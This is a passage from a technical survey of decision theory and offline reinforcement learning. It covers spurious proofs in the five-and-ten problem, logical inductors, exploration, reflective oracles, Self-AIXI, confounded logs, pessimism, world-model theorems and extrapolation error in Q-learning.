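Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical error, and searching longer only makes the agent more likely to find it. Like an agent with a dogmatic prior, this agent never tests its belief about the $10, but here the belief is vacuously true rather than false, because the agent does not take the $10.

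The outcome depends partly on how the agent searches for proofs. If it looks for the shortest proofs about either action and then takes the better one, it takes the $10, because the genuine proofs are very short in this universe. In a more complicated universe with the same payoffs, the genuine proofs are longer, but the spurious ones need not be much longer. Uncertainty about the situation often doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still apply the same reasoning to the case where it does.

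### Bets that never come due

Agents that learn from experience can get stuck in a similar way. A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs output, and revises them so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts against it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and each time takes the bill that a logical inductor gives the higher expected payoff.

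The inductor works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the money. Each day, this trader bets that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5, and separately that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10. Both bets are conditional, so everyone gets their stake back if the condition is false.

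Because this trader is rich enough to set the prices, the agent expects $5 from taking the $5 bill and nothing from taking the $10 bill, so it takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5 bill and its bet about the $10 bill is void, so it has lost nothing and can make the same bets the next day. A trader that bets that the $10 bill is worth $10 also gets its stake back every time, so it never becomes rich enough to move the price. The market still counts as a logical inductor because nobody can profit from its error.

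One reader of the post proposed making the market always give each action at least a small probability. Another replied that this would not work because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 some of the time.

Garrabrant's construction shows that being a logical inductor does not ensure sensible beliefs about untaken actions, and the spurious proof shows that sound logic doesn't ensure them either. Neither example shows how often agents would go wrong in practice. The market in Garrabrant's construction fails because a hostile trader starts with most of the money. A reply below the post explains that researchers consider such worst cases partly because logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely. It also says that problems found this way can be expected to correspond to real ones in very capable systems, but calls this a difficult question.

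### What random exploration reveals

The usual fix is to force the agent to take each action occasionally, at random. If the agent has a 1% chance each day of being forced to take the $10, the rich trader's bet on the $10 is settled after about 100 days on average, and the trader loses its stake. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the $10 almost all the time.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory and ordinary choices as different cases and learn nothing about the ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest ensuring this with a rule that the agent takes a different action if it becomes too sure which one it will take.

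However, an action may have different results when others can predict it. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an excellent judge of character interviews an applicant for a job as a security guard. A theft that results from rare random exploration may benefit the applicant, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or treats it as a one-off, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy doesn't get the job.

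Garrabrant gives a version with money, shown here with illustrative numbers. Each day the agent gets the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability the inductor gave to its taking the $5. While it takes the $5 on 99% of days, it gets $104 on those days and $109 on the days when exploration makes it take the $10. It learns that taking the $10 earns $5 more, so it switches. The inductor's probability that it takes the $5 then falls to about 1%, and the agent ends up with about $11 a day.

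The agent's data were accurate, since taking the $10 unpredictably does bring $5 more. But the data didn't cover what happens when the agent takes the $10 predictably. For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't predict the random defections, so it doesn't punish them, and the agent concludes that defecting leads to a better outcome.

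A good choice may also depend on what the agent would have done after a different observation. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob's probability stays at 50%. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws one. She then loses 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card.

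In *updateless decision theory*, Alice handles this case by following the rule she would have chosen before drawing. This requires a prior that covers every situation she might meet. Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to, so nobody knows how to combine logical inductors with updateless decision theory.

### A predictor that reads the agent's uncertainty

An agent that gives each of its options a positive probability never divides by zero, but it may still be unable to expect itself to choose well. Hoang (2020) proves this in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* by separating the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides.

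The agent must choose one of n closed boxes. A predictor has the same data and prior as the agent, so it can calculate the probability the agent assigns to choosing each box. The predictor puts a reward of 1 in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n and leaves the others empty. Such a box always exists, because n probabilities that sum to 1 cannot all be greater than 1/n.

The agent knows how the predictor works, so it knows which box holds the reward. It also gives itself a probability of at most 1/n of choosing that box. With ten boxes, it is therefore at least 90% sure that it is about to make a choice it considers bad.

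With two boxes, if the agent thinks it will take the left one with probability 70%, the reward is in the right one. If this makes the agent expect to take the right box, the reward is in the left one instead. The agent can still get the reward if its decision procedure picks the box that, according to its beliefs, it was unlikely to take. The theorem therefore limits only the reward an agent can expect to get, which may be less than it receives.

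Hoang explains that the theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI's expected reward for an action does not depend on how probable it thought the action was. Each environment in AIXI's mixture receives AIXI's actions as input but not its beliefs. This assumption restricts what the world can be like, because if AIXI were part of its environment, something else there could analyse it and base the rewards on its beliefs.

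Hoang also applies this approach to Newcomb's problem. In Hoang's version, the predictor has all of the agent's data and perhaps more. It calculates a probability ω that the agent will take only the closed box, then fills that box with probability ω. Let p be the agent's own probability of taking only the closed box. From these assumptions, the closed box is more likely to be full if the agent takes it alone than if it takes both, by

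$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\omega)}{p(1-p)},$$

where Var(ω) is the variance of ω according to the agent's beliefs. If the predictor has no extra data, ω equals p and the difference is zero, so the agent prefers both boxes. If the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do, the difference is one. With $1,000 in the open box and a possible million in the closed one, the agent prefers the closed box alone once the difference exceeds 0.001.

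### Reflective oracles

An environment's output can also depend on the predictor's beliefs, as when it always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Ordinary Solomonoff induction doesn't include such environments among its hypotheses, because they would have to compute the predictor's beliefs, which no program can do. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) solves this problem by giving the programs in the mixture access to a reflective oracle, which Kusum later used for selected bits.

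A program can query the oracle about whether some program prints a 1 with probability greater than a number p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Consider a program that queries whether it will itself print a 1 with probability above one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is "yes" and a 1 if the answer is "no". The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it gives each answer half of the time, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

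The predictor learns to give each bit a probability of one half in the hostile environment. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor prove that its predictions converge to the truth in every environment that a program with the oracle can compute.

To compare actions, an agent also needs outcomes for the ones it doesn't take. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) assumes that the agent has a program W(a), which takes the agent's action a as input and returns what would happen. In the real world, a is the action the agent takes. For any other action, the outcome is what W returns when given that action instead, as if someone had replaced the signal from the agent's decision-making part.

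In the five-and-ten problem, let action 0 be taking the $10, with a utility of 1, and let action 1 be taking the $5, with a utility of 0.5. The agent writes a program that prints a 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(W(1))-u(W(0))+1}{2}=\frac{0.5-1+1}{2}=0.25$$

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. It isn't, so the agent takes the $10. The agent may know in advance that it will do this, but no harm follows, because it never conditions on its own action.

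If several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some choice of oracle. For example, suppose two players each choose which side of a coin to show, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The oracle's random answers then make each player show heads half the time.

These results assume that W(a) is the right model for every action. An agent that learns its model from experience has a guarantee only for the sequence that occurs, as with ordinary Solomonoff induction. The oracle leaves predictions outside that sequence less constrained. In Kusum's definition, if a program prints a 1 with probability 0.3, prints a 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its probability of a 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Two oracles can therefore complete a hypothesis differently after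 a history that never occurs, and no observation would show which is right.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter are still optimistic about the approach because a program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit. A program can therefore also approximate the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle, and the approximation improves the longer the program runs.

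### An agent that predicts its own later actions

AIXI plans its whole future before each action. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called Self-AIXI that plans only one step and predicts the rest of its own behaviour. Like AIXI, it has a mixture over environments. It also has a mixture over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. For each possible action, it calculates the reward it expects if it takes that action and then behaves as the policy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

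The outcome of an untaken action therefore consists of the environment's response, which comes from a mixture that treats actions as inputs, and what the agent would do next.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's tends to zero along the histories that Self-AIXI produces, when both values are calculated under the environment mixture. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

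The proof assumes that the mixture over policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the mixture, so adding the policy to the mixture can change the policy. Two agents that model each other have the same difficulty, known as the *grain of truth problem*. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best policies for agents whose priors cover that class. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective oracles make it easy to find a suitable class for Self-AIXI too.

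The proof also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the value of the agent's predicted behaviour must not fall much further short of the best achievable value after the worst possible next action than after the action the agent takes. If each reward counts 10% less than the one before, the shortfall may be at most about 11% larger on average. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases, but Wyeth objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion.

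Wyeth illustrates the objection with an agent on an island. The agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Jumping in gives 0 at that step, after which swimming gives 1 at every step and sinking gives 0. With the same discounting, jumping and then swimming has a value of 0.9. But if the agent thinks it would choose to sink with 60% probability, it values jumping at 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so it stays.

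Once in the water, the agent would choose to swim. It mispredicts its own behaviour after a history it hasn't visited, and staying on the island keeps it from finding out. AIXI would jump because it treats its later actions as choices it will make well. In this example the gap is 50% larger in the water (0.6) than on the island (0.4), so the assumption fails.

Kim and Lee have since proved an approximate optimality result for Self-AIXI without this assumption. They developed their method for an agent that explores at a constant rate, and an islander that explored this way would eventually jump and discover that it swims. Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a clearer one, that the agent is nearly certain it will keep choosing by the same rule, but now marks the proof as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

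### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a single mixture over *universes*, which generate the agent's actions and percepts together. As with the joint mixture, the agent predicts the outcome of an untaken action by conditioning the mixture on that action.

The paper proves that if each agent's mixture contains the true universe, interacting agents come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. This equilibrium resembles Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, but each agent's beliefs also cover how its own actions are linked to those of others. Further conditions are needed for the agents to approach an equilibrium based on the true links.

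The difference matters for cooperation. Suppose that in each round of a prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. An agent that cares only about the next round believes that if it defected, the other player would also defect with probability q. Its expected payoff from defecting is then 5 − 4q. If q is above one half, this is less than 3, so the agent keeps cooperating. Its belief is sensible if the other player is a copy of the agent. But if the other player is a simple program that always cooperates, the agent would get 2 more per round by defecting. Both hypotheses fit the same history of mutual cooperation, so if they also predict the agent's own actions equally well, the history never favours one over the other.

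With a reflective oracle, it makes little difference on the actual history whether the agent uses one mixture for everything, as here, or separate mixtures for policies and environments, as in Self-AIXI. Wyeth shows that each approach assigns every history at least a constant fraction of the probability the other assigns it. But the two may disagree about untaken actions, as $M_1$ and $M_0$ did about what follows a 1.

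### Learning about one's own hardware

Critics call AIXI "Cartesian" because it treats itself as separate from the physical world, and some of them doubt that it could learn about the machine it runs on. Defenders reply that AIXI can learn any computable fact about its hardware that affects its percepts. For example, suppose a wiring fault permanently swaps a robot's left and right arms. AIXI chooses "left arm", sees the right arm move, and learns the new rule. A world with such a fault is a computable environment, so AIXI's mixture already includes it. AIXI may not know that a falling anvil would destroy it before this happens, but any learner without related evidence has the same problem. In a discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one of AIXI's critics denies ever claiming that Solomonoff's method of updating cannot learn such facts.

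The reply is convincing for faults that occur after AIXI has chosen an action. Wyeth describes a harder case, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer, making it misbehave. Whether AIXI learns to avoid those rooms depends on which action enters its history. If the history contains the action AIXI intended, it can learn that intending a good action in those rooms leads to bad results. But if the history contains what the robot actually did, AIXI sees a bad action followed by its usual bad results, so it goes back into the rooms, planning to behave properly.

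Wyeth and Hutter devised a version of AIXI that recalculates at every step what it would have chosen and treats any difference from the actual action as caused by the environment. An agent that predicts its own actions does not need this change, because it can learn that it tends to misbehave in those rooms. But it is also prone to the kind of self-doubt that keeps the swimmer on the island.

### Whether there is a fact to learn

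One response to all of these problems is that no fact makes a belief about an untaken action correct or incorrect. On this view, counterfactuals are part of the model an agent uses to make decisions, and the agent may choose a different model. The five-and-ten problem gives this view some support, because an agent that takes the $5 would also get $5 in a universe that pays $5 for either bill. Similarly, many different programs W(a) return the same outcome for the action the agent takes.

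Demski and Garrabrant find this view incomplete. They agree that correct counterfactuals seem easy to write down only because whoever states the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, a division that an agent inside the world cannot observe. But they argue that calling counterfactuals subjective does not explain how intelligent agents make good decisions. A person who knows she will take the $10 might believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind, and still take the $10. A formal agent can believe something equally absurd about taking the $10 and take the $5 because of it.

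If the program for the universe is fixed, an agent program that takes the $10 gets $10 and one that takes the $5 gets $5, whatever the agent's model is. We can therefore say that the first program is better without deciding what the second would have received if it had acted differently. But only someone outside the universe, who can run it with different agents, can make this comparison. An agent inside the universe can explore when similar choices recur, and its beliefs can then converge to the results of taking an action unpredictably. If an agent faces a choice only once and can foresee what it will do, it has neither kind of evidence, and its belief about the action it won't take depends on the model it started with.

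## What can be proved from a fixed record of actions

An agent that is still acting can test a belief it doubts, at some risk, but often nobody can run the test. *Offline reinforcement learning* is the problem of choosing a policy from a fixed record of past actions and their results, with no new trials. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital, which cannot go back and treat its past patients differently and so has to improve its treatment rules using its existing records. Each entry in such a record, or *log*, contains a state (such as a patient's condition), an action, a reward and the next state.

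### Two environments with the same log

Suppose a hospital has always used treatment A, which cures 50% of patients, and has never used treatment B. In one possible environment B cures 80% of patients, and in another it cures 20%. Both environments produce any given log with the same probability, so no analysis of the log, however long it is, can tell them apart.

Any method that estimates B's cure rate from this log has an expected error of at least 30 percentage points in one of the two environments. If a method recommends B with probability q, its expected loss compared with the better treatment is 0.3(1 − q) in the first environment and 0.3q in the second, so its expected loss is at least 0.15 in one of them.

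As with the universal predictors $M_1$ and $M_0$, the data leave the odds between the two environments where the prior put them.

### Measuring coverage

If the log contains B only rarely, the data still constrain beliefs about it. Suppose doctors gave B to 1% of 10,000 patients. With 100 results, the standard error of B's cure rate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/100}=0.05$. For A, with 9,900 results, it is at most about 0.005. Halving the error for B would take 40,000 records in total if B's share stayed the same.

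A policy that acts over many steps also affects which states come up. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of log entries with that state and action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the policy's *coverage coefficient* (usually called the concentrability coefficient) as

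$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} .$$

The coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100 for the policy "always give B" and about 1.01 for "always give A". If a policy would reach a state-action pair that is not in the log, the coefficient is infinite.

Much of the older theory required a small coefficient for all policies at once, so the log had to include even actions that no sensible doctor would take. Theorists have since weakened this requirement, so that the log only has to cover a single comparison policy, usually the best one. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), they have also settled how much data the best possible model-based method needs under the weaker requirement.

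### What pessimism guarantees

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the obvious method, picking the action with the highest average reward in the log, can fail even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the log. Suppose the best treatment always gives a reward of 1/2. Twenty other treatments each give 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, and each appears in the log once. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of them gave a 1, in which case the method picks a treatment whose true average reward is half that of the best one.

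*Pessimism* avoids this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each average. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' version, the penalty for an action with n records is

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where k is the number of actions and δ is the accepted probability of error. With 21 treatments and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.83 for a treatment with one record and 0.018 for one with 10,000. The lucky treatment now scores 1 − 1.83 = −0.83, while the best one scores 0.48. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) had already used a similar design.

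The proof for a single choice is short. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action's true mean r lies within its penalty b of its average $\hat r$ in the log. Let $\hat a$ be the action that pessimism picks and a any other action in the log. Then

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a)-b(a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2b(a).$$

The middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest score. The final bound includes only the penalty for the comparison action a, so ignorance about the other actions does not weaken it. In the log with 9,900 records of A and 100 of B, the action that pessimism chooses is worse than A by at most 0.03 and worse than B by at most 0.30. Rashidinejad and colleagues extend the method to many steps. If the best policy has a finite coefficient $C^*$, the shortfall against it shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for N records, ignoring logarithmic factors and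 factors that depend on the number of states and the planning horizon.

The comparison policy need not be the best one. Suppose doctors used A and B equally often and never used C, which is better than both. C's value can't be learned from the log, but if the data show that A beats B, then always giving A improves on what the doctors did. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore go too far in saying that no method can guarantee an improvement if the log does not cover the best policy. The lack of coverage only prevents a guarantee of coming close to the best policy.

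Pessimism does not produce correct beliefs about actions outside the log. It gives an untried treatment the same low score whether that treatment would cure everyone or no one. In the example with two environments, it always recommends A, which loses 0.3 if B is better. Choosing by coin flip would cut the worst loss to 0.15, but would do 0.15 worse than A if B is bad. Pessimism makes sense if the priority is to avoid doing worse than current practice.

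One can sometimes do better by knowing who produced the log. Suppose doctors gave the best treatment to two thirds of patients. Another of Rashidinejad and colleagues' bounds then implies that copying the most common treatment has an expected loss of at most 0.3% of the maximum reward after 100 records. This method ignores the outcomes. It depends on knowing that the doctors usually chose well, which nobody can learn from the treatment frequencies alone.

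### Extrapolating with a value function

Real problems often have far more states than the log has entries, so the learner must generalise from the states it has seen. Learners usually assume *realizability*, which means that the true values (the expected future reward for each action in each state) belong to some manageable class of functions. This can be enough to generalise in a one-step problem. For example, if a drug's effect is proportional to the dose, good data on doses of 1 and 2 also determine the effect of a dose of 3.

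Even under the same assumption, the amount of data needed to evaluate a policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the values of every policy are linear in d known features and that the log covers all the features equally well. They prove that evaluating a policy over H steps can still take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records.

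With eight features, their example has four ordinary states at each step and one special state that never appears in the log. Linearity gives the special state twice the value of taking a particular action in an ordinary state. That action earns no reward and leads to the next step's special state, so the two have equal value. Values therefore double with each step back from the end. The only informative entries in the log are final rewards of +1 or −1. The policy's value is 0 if these rewards average zero and 1 if they average $2^{-H}$. With $H = 20$ steps, the learner must distinguish an average of zero from an average of about one in a million, which takes about a trillion records.

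Here the log contains the answer, because linearity connects the unlogged states to the logged ones. In other cases even unlimited data are not enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) cites such a result for problems with only two states. In a simple case, the first state gives no reward and always leads to the second, which gives the same unknown reward forever. If each reward counts 10% less than the one before, the first state is always worth 0.9 times the second. A learner who knows this ratio has only one number left to find, but every value of that number fits a log that contains only moves out of the first state.

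Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that make evaluation feasible. One is that the log closely resembles what the policy under evaluation would encounter. The other is *completeness*, which means that calculating the current step's value from any function in the class, used as the next step's value, gives a function that is also in the class. Errors then add up from step to step instead of multiplying. Foster and colleagues point out, however, that adding a single function to the class can break completeness. A more flexible model may therefore satisfy it less well.

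Such a condition is needed even when the data cover every policy. Foster and colleagues construct problems in which the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for all policies and the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is right. With S states, any method needs on the order of $S^{1/3}$ records. The log mixes states that matter with states that no policy can reach, and the learner can't tell them apart. A variant in which real policies produced all the data is also hard.

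That left open whether completeness is enough when the log covers only the best policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that it isn't. In the paper's example, the first action leads through one of many intermediate states to either station A or station B. The log contains the same single action at both stations, and that action pays 1 at B and less at A. Station A also has two actions that the log doesn't contain, one paying 1 and the other −2.

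The best achievable reward is therefore 1 at both stations, and the learner can know this. But at A it does not know which untried action gives a reward of 1, so it needs to reach B, and it is hard to tell from the log which first action leads there. Each entry covers a single step, so the learner must either find the same intermediate state in two entries or detect a small difference Δ between the immediate rewards of the two first actions. With a trillion intermediate states and a Δ of 0.001, either method takes about a million records, apart from constant factors. In a longer version of the problem, finding the right first action is hard even when the log records whole journeys.

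Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating values and choosing a safe policy are separate problems. Completeness helps with estimating values. To choose a safe policy, it is enough that the best action in each state is clearly better than the next best, or that the objective penalises departures from a reference policy.

### Causes that the log leaves out

All of these results assume that the log records everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. A *hidden confounder* is a common cause of both that is missing from the log (*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, 2026).

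Suppose half of all patients are frail, which doctors can see at the bedside but do not write down. A drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 40% for frail patients and from 80% to 90% for the others. Doctors give it to 80% of frail patients and 20% of the others. Among patients who got the drug, the recovery rate is

$$0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.9=50\%,$$

and among those who did not it is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 70%. Anyone who takes the log at face value will conclude that the drug does harm. In fact, giving it to everyone would produce a recovery rate of 65%, compared with 55% for giving it to no one.

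Coverage is excellent here, since each option makes up half of the log and has a coefficient of 2. More records would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. An environment without frailty, in which the drug does lower recovery from 70% to 50%, would produce the same log, so no amount of data can separate this pair of environments either. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that good coverage leads to near-optimal policies only when there are no such hidden causes.

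The log still limits what the truth can be. Half of the patients got the drug, and half of those recovered. The patients who didn't get the drug might all have recovered with it, or none of them might have. The recovery rate if everyone got the drug is therefore between 25% and 75%, and by the same reasoning the rate if no one got it is between 35% and 85%. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion, that without further causal knowledge such a log can narrow the range of an action's expected reward but cannot determine it.

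Narrower ranges require an assumption about the confounder. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a *sensitivity model*, which limits how much the hidden cause can change the odds of treatment. In the example, frailty raises the odds from 1 to 4, and its absence lowers them to 1/4. If we assume a factor of at most four in either direction, the range for the drug narrows to 31–69% and the range without it to 44–81%. Both contain the true rates, but they overlap too much to decide between the options. If we assume a factor of at most 1.5, the ranges become 42–58% and 62–75%. These no longer overlap, but choosing by them would lead us to the wrong option, and we can't tell from the log which assumption is right.

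Penalties for small samples do not address this problem. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends pessimism for gaps in coverage and causal adjustment for confounding. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends pessimism to confounding by choosing the policy that does best in the worst environment compatible with the confounded data. With no limit on the confounder, this approach would withhold the drug in the example, because withholding it guarantees at least 35% and giving it guarantees only 25%. The 35% guarantee is correct, but giving the drug would have been better.

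### What a competent agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent performs well enough on a wide enough range of goals, its policy must encode an accurate model of its environment.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and does not randomise. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Then for any transition with true probability p, one can calculate an estimate from the agent's policy whose error is at most

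$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For n = 101, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this is about 0.075.

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.7, and it must choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. A perfect agent chooses the second goal when r is small and switches to the first when r reaches about 70, so the switching point reveals the probability.

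The theorem covers every transition, including those the agent has never made, but it is consistent with the two-environment argument because it applies only to agents that are already competent. Suppose the robot has never pushed the door, which opens with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in another. If it must bet on whether the door will open more than 50 times in 100 pushes, either bet almost certainly fails in one of the two environments. An agent with no evidence about the door therefore can't be competent at such goals in both. The theorem shows that competence implies knowledge, but it does not explain how an agent could become competent without trying the action.

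The theorem also does not cover agents that are good only at goals that never involve the door, or agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that perfect performance at one-step goals is compatible with any value of a transition probability. Even for a generally competent agent, the model may be poor for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound above allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times p.

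Two papers extend the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that randomise and agents that see only part of the state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers a model from an agent's estimated values instead of its actions. An action's value depends on the probabilities of the next states and on what those states are worth, so values for enough different reward functions determine the probabilities. In one experiment, an agent trained only to reach positions with a simulated arm contained a model good enough to train policies for velocity goals. This shows transfer to new goals, but if the agent's values for an untried action are wrong, the model recovered from them will be wrong about that action too.

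In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent meets the original condition. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its action from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a sufficiently long goal on which it fails more often than that. They therefore test the agent's competence one transition at a time and guarantee the model's accuracy only for transitions where the agent passes.

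In the experiments, agents built models from random exploration and treated all outcomes of never-visited transitions as equally likely. The models recovered from the agents' behaviour were accurate for transitions that passed the test, and became more accurate as the goals got longer. The error stayed high for transitions that failed. In a maze with 625 states, an agent planned almost perfectly when it had to fetch a key and open a door at transitions that had passed, but it often moved in loops when its task depended on transitions that had failed.

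The test requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or data. Behaviour alone is not enough, because Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

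## Experiments and medical uses of learning from fixed records

When a log contains no examples of an action, the learner's assumptions determine its beliefs about that action. If the learner is a neural network, these beliefs can also make its estimates less accurate for actions that the log covers well.

### How an overestimate spreads

Most of the learners in this section use some form of *Q-learning*. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. For each log entry, with reward r and next state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

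$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where γ is the discount factor. The log supplies r and s′, but the maximum runs over all actions, including those nobody took in s′. The network extrapolates to those actions, and the maximum tends to select the ones it overestimates. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 on average. The update then carries this error into Q(s, a), and later updates carry it into earlier states.

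Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. One of their examples amounts to a world with two rooms. In the first room, pressing a button gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second. In the second, the agent gets no reward whether it walks back or presses the button, which leaves it where it is. The log contains only the best move in each room, which is pressing the button in the first and walking back in the second.

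With γ = 0.9, pressing in the first room is worth 5.26 and walking back is worth 4.74. A learner that values an action by averaging logged cases of the same action has only one case of each. It therefore values pressing at 5.26 in both rooms, presses the button in the second room and stays there forever.

So far the estimates for the logged moves are correct. But Q-learning would also use the guess about the second room's button in its updates, which raises the estimated value of pressing in the first room to 10. If the network rates the second button 20% higher than the first, each update multiplies the estimate by 1.08 and adds 1. After 100 updates, the estimate exceeds 27,000.

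An agent that could act would press the second button, get nothing and lower its estimate. With a fixed log, the overestimate lasts.

### Two learners with the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. One agent controlled the robot and learned from the results. A second agent used the same algorithm, DDPG, and trained on the same data, but never controlled the robot during training. The second agent did much worse in every trial. (The paper shows the gap in graphs and gives no average scores.)

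The problem persisted with two other logs of a million steps each. One came from an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions, so the log covered many states and actions. The other came from a trained expert. The agent that learned from the expert's log soon switched to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) repeated the paired experiment on 57 Atari video games. The idea came from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two young animals saw the same things but only one controlled their movement, and only that one developed normal vision. The passive network generally failed as well. Both networks gave similar values to the actions the active network usually took, but their values for other actions were less similar. On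 average, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of states.

Ostrovski and colleagues also tested how much of the failure comes from feeding estimates back into updates. They trained the passive network on the active network's update targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. In another test, they copied a trained player and continued to train the copy on games played by the frozen original. The copy's play collapsed, even when it learned only to predict the scores that followed each move, with no feedback from its own estimates. Feedback therefore makes the problem worse, but the root cause is that the network generalises badly to actions that are rare in the data.

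The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive player's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

### Keeping the policy close to the log

Researchers have developed three main remedies, and many methods combine them. The first is to choose only actions that resemble logged ones. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, trains a second network to propose actions like those in the log, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This is plain imitation if there is one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the proposals become more numerous and the adjustments larger. BCQ matched or beat the policy that produced the data in every test, including one where that policy was an expert that acted at random 30% of the time. TD3+BC, a simpler method, maximises estimated value minus a penalty for departing from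 the logged actions, and ReBRAC refines it.

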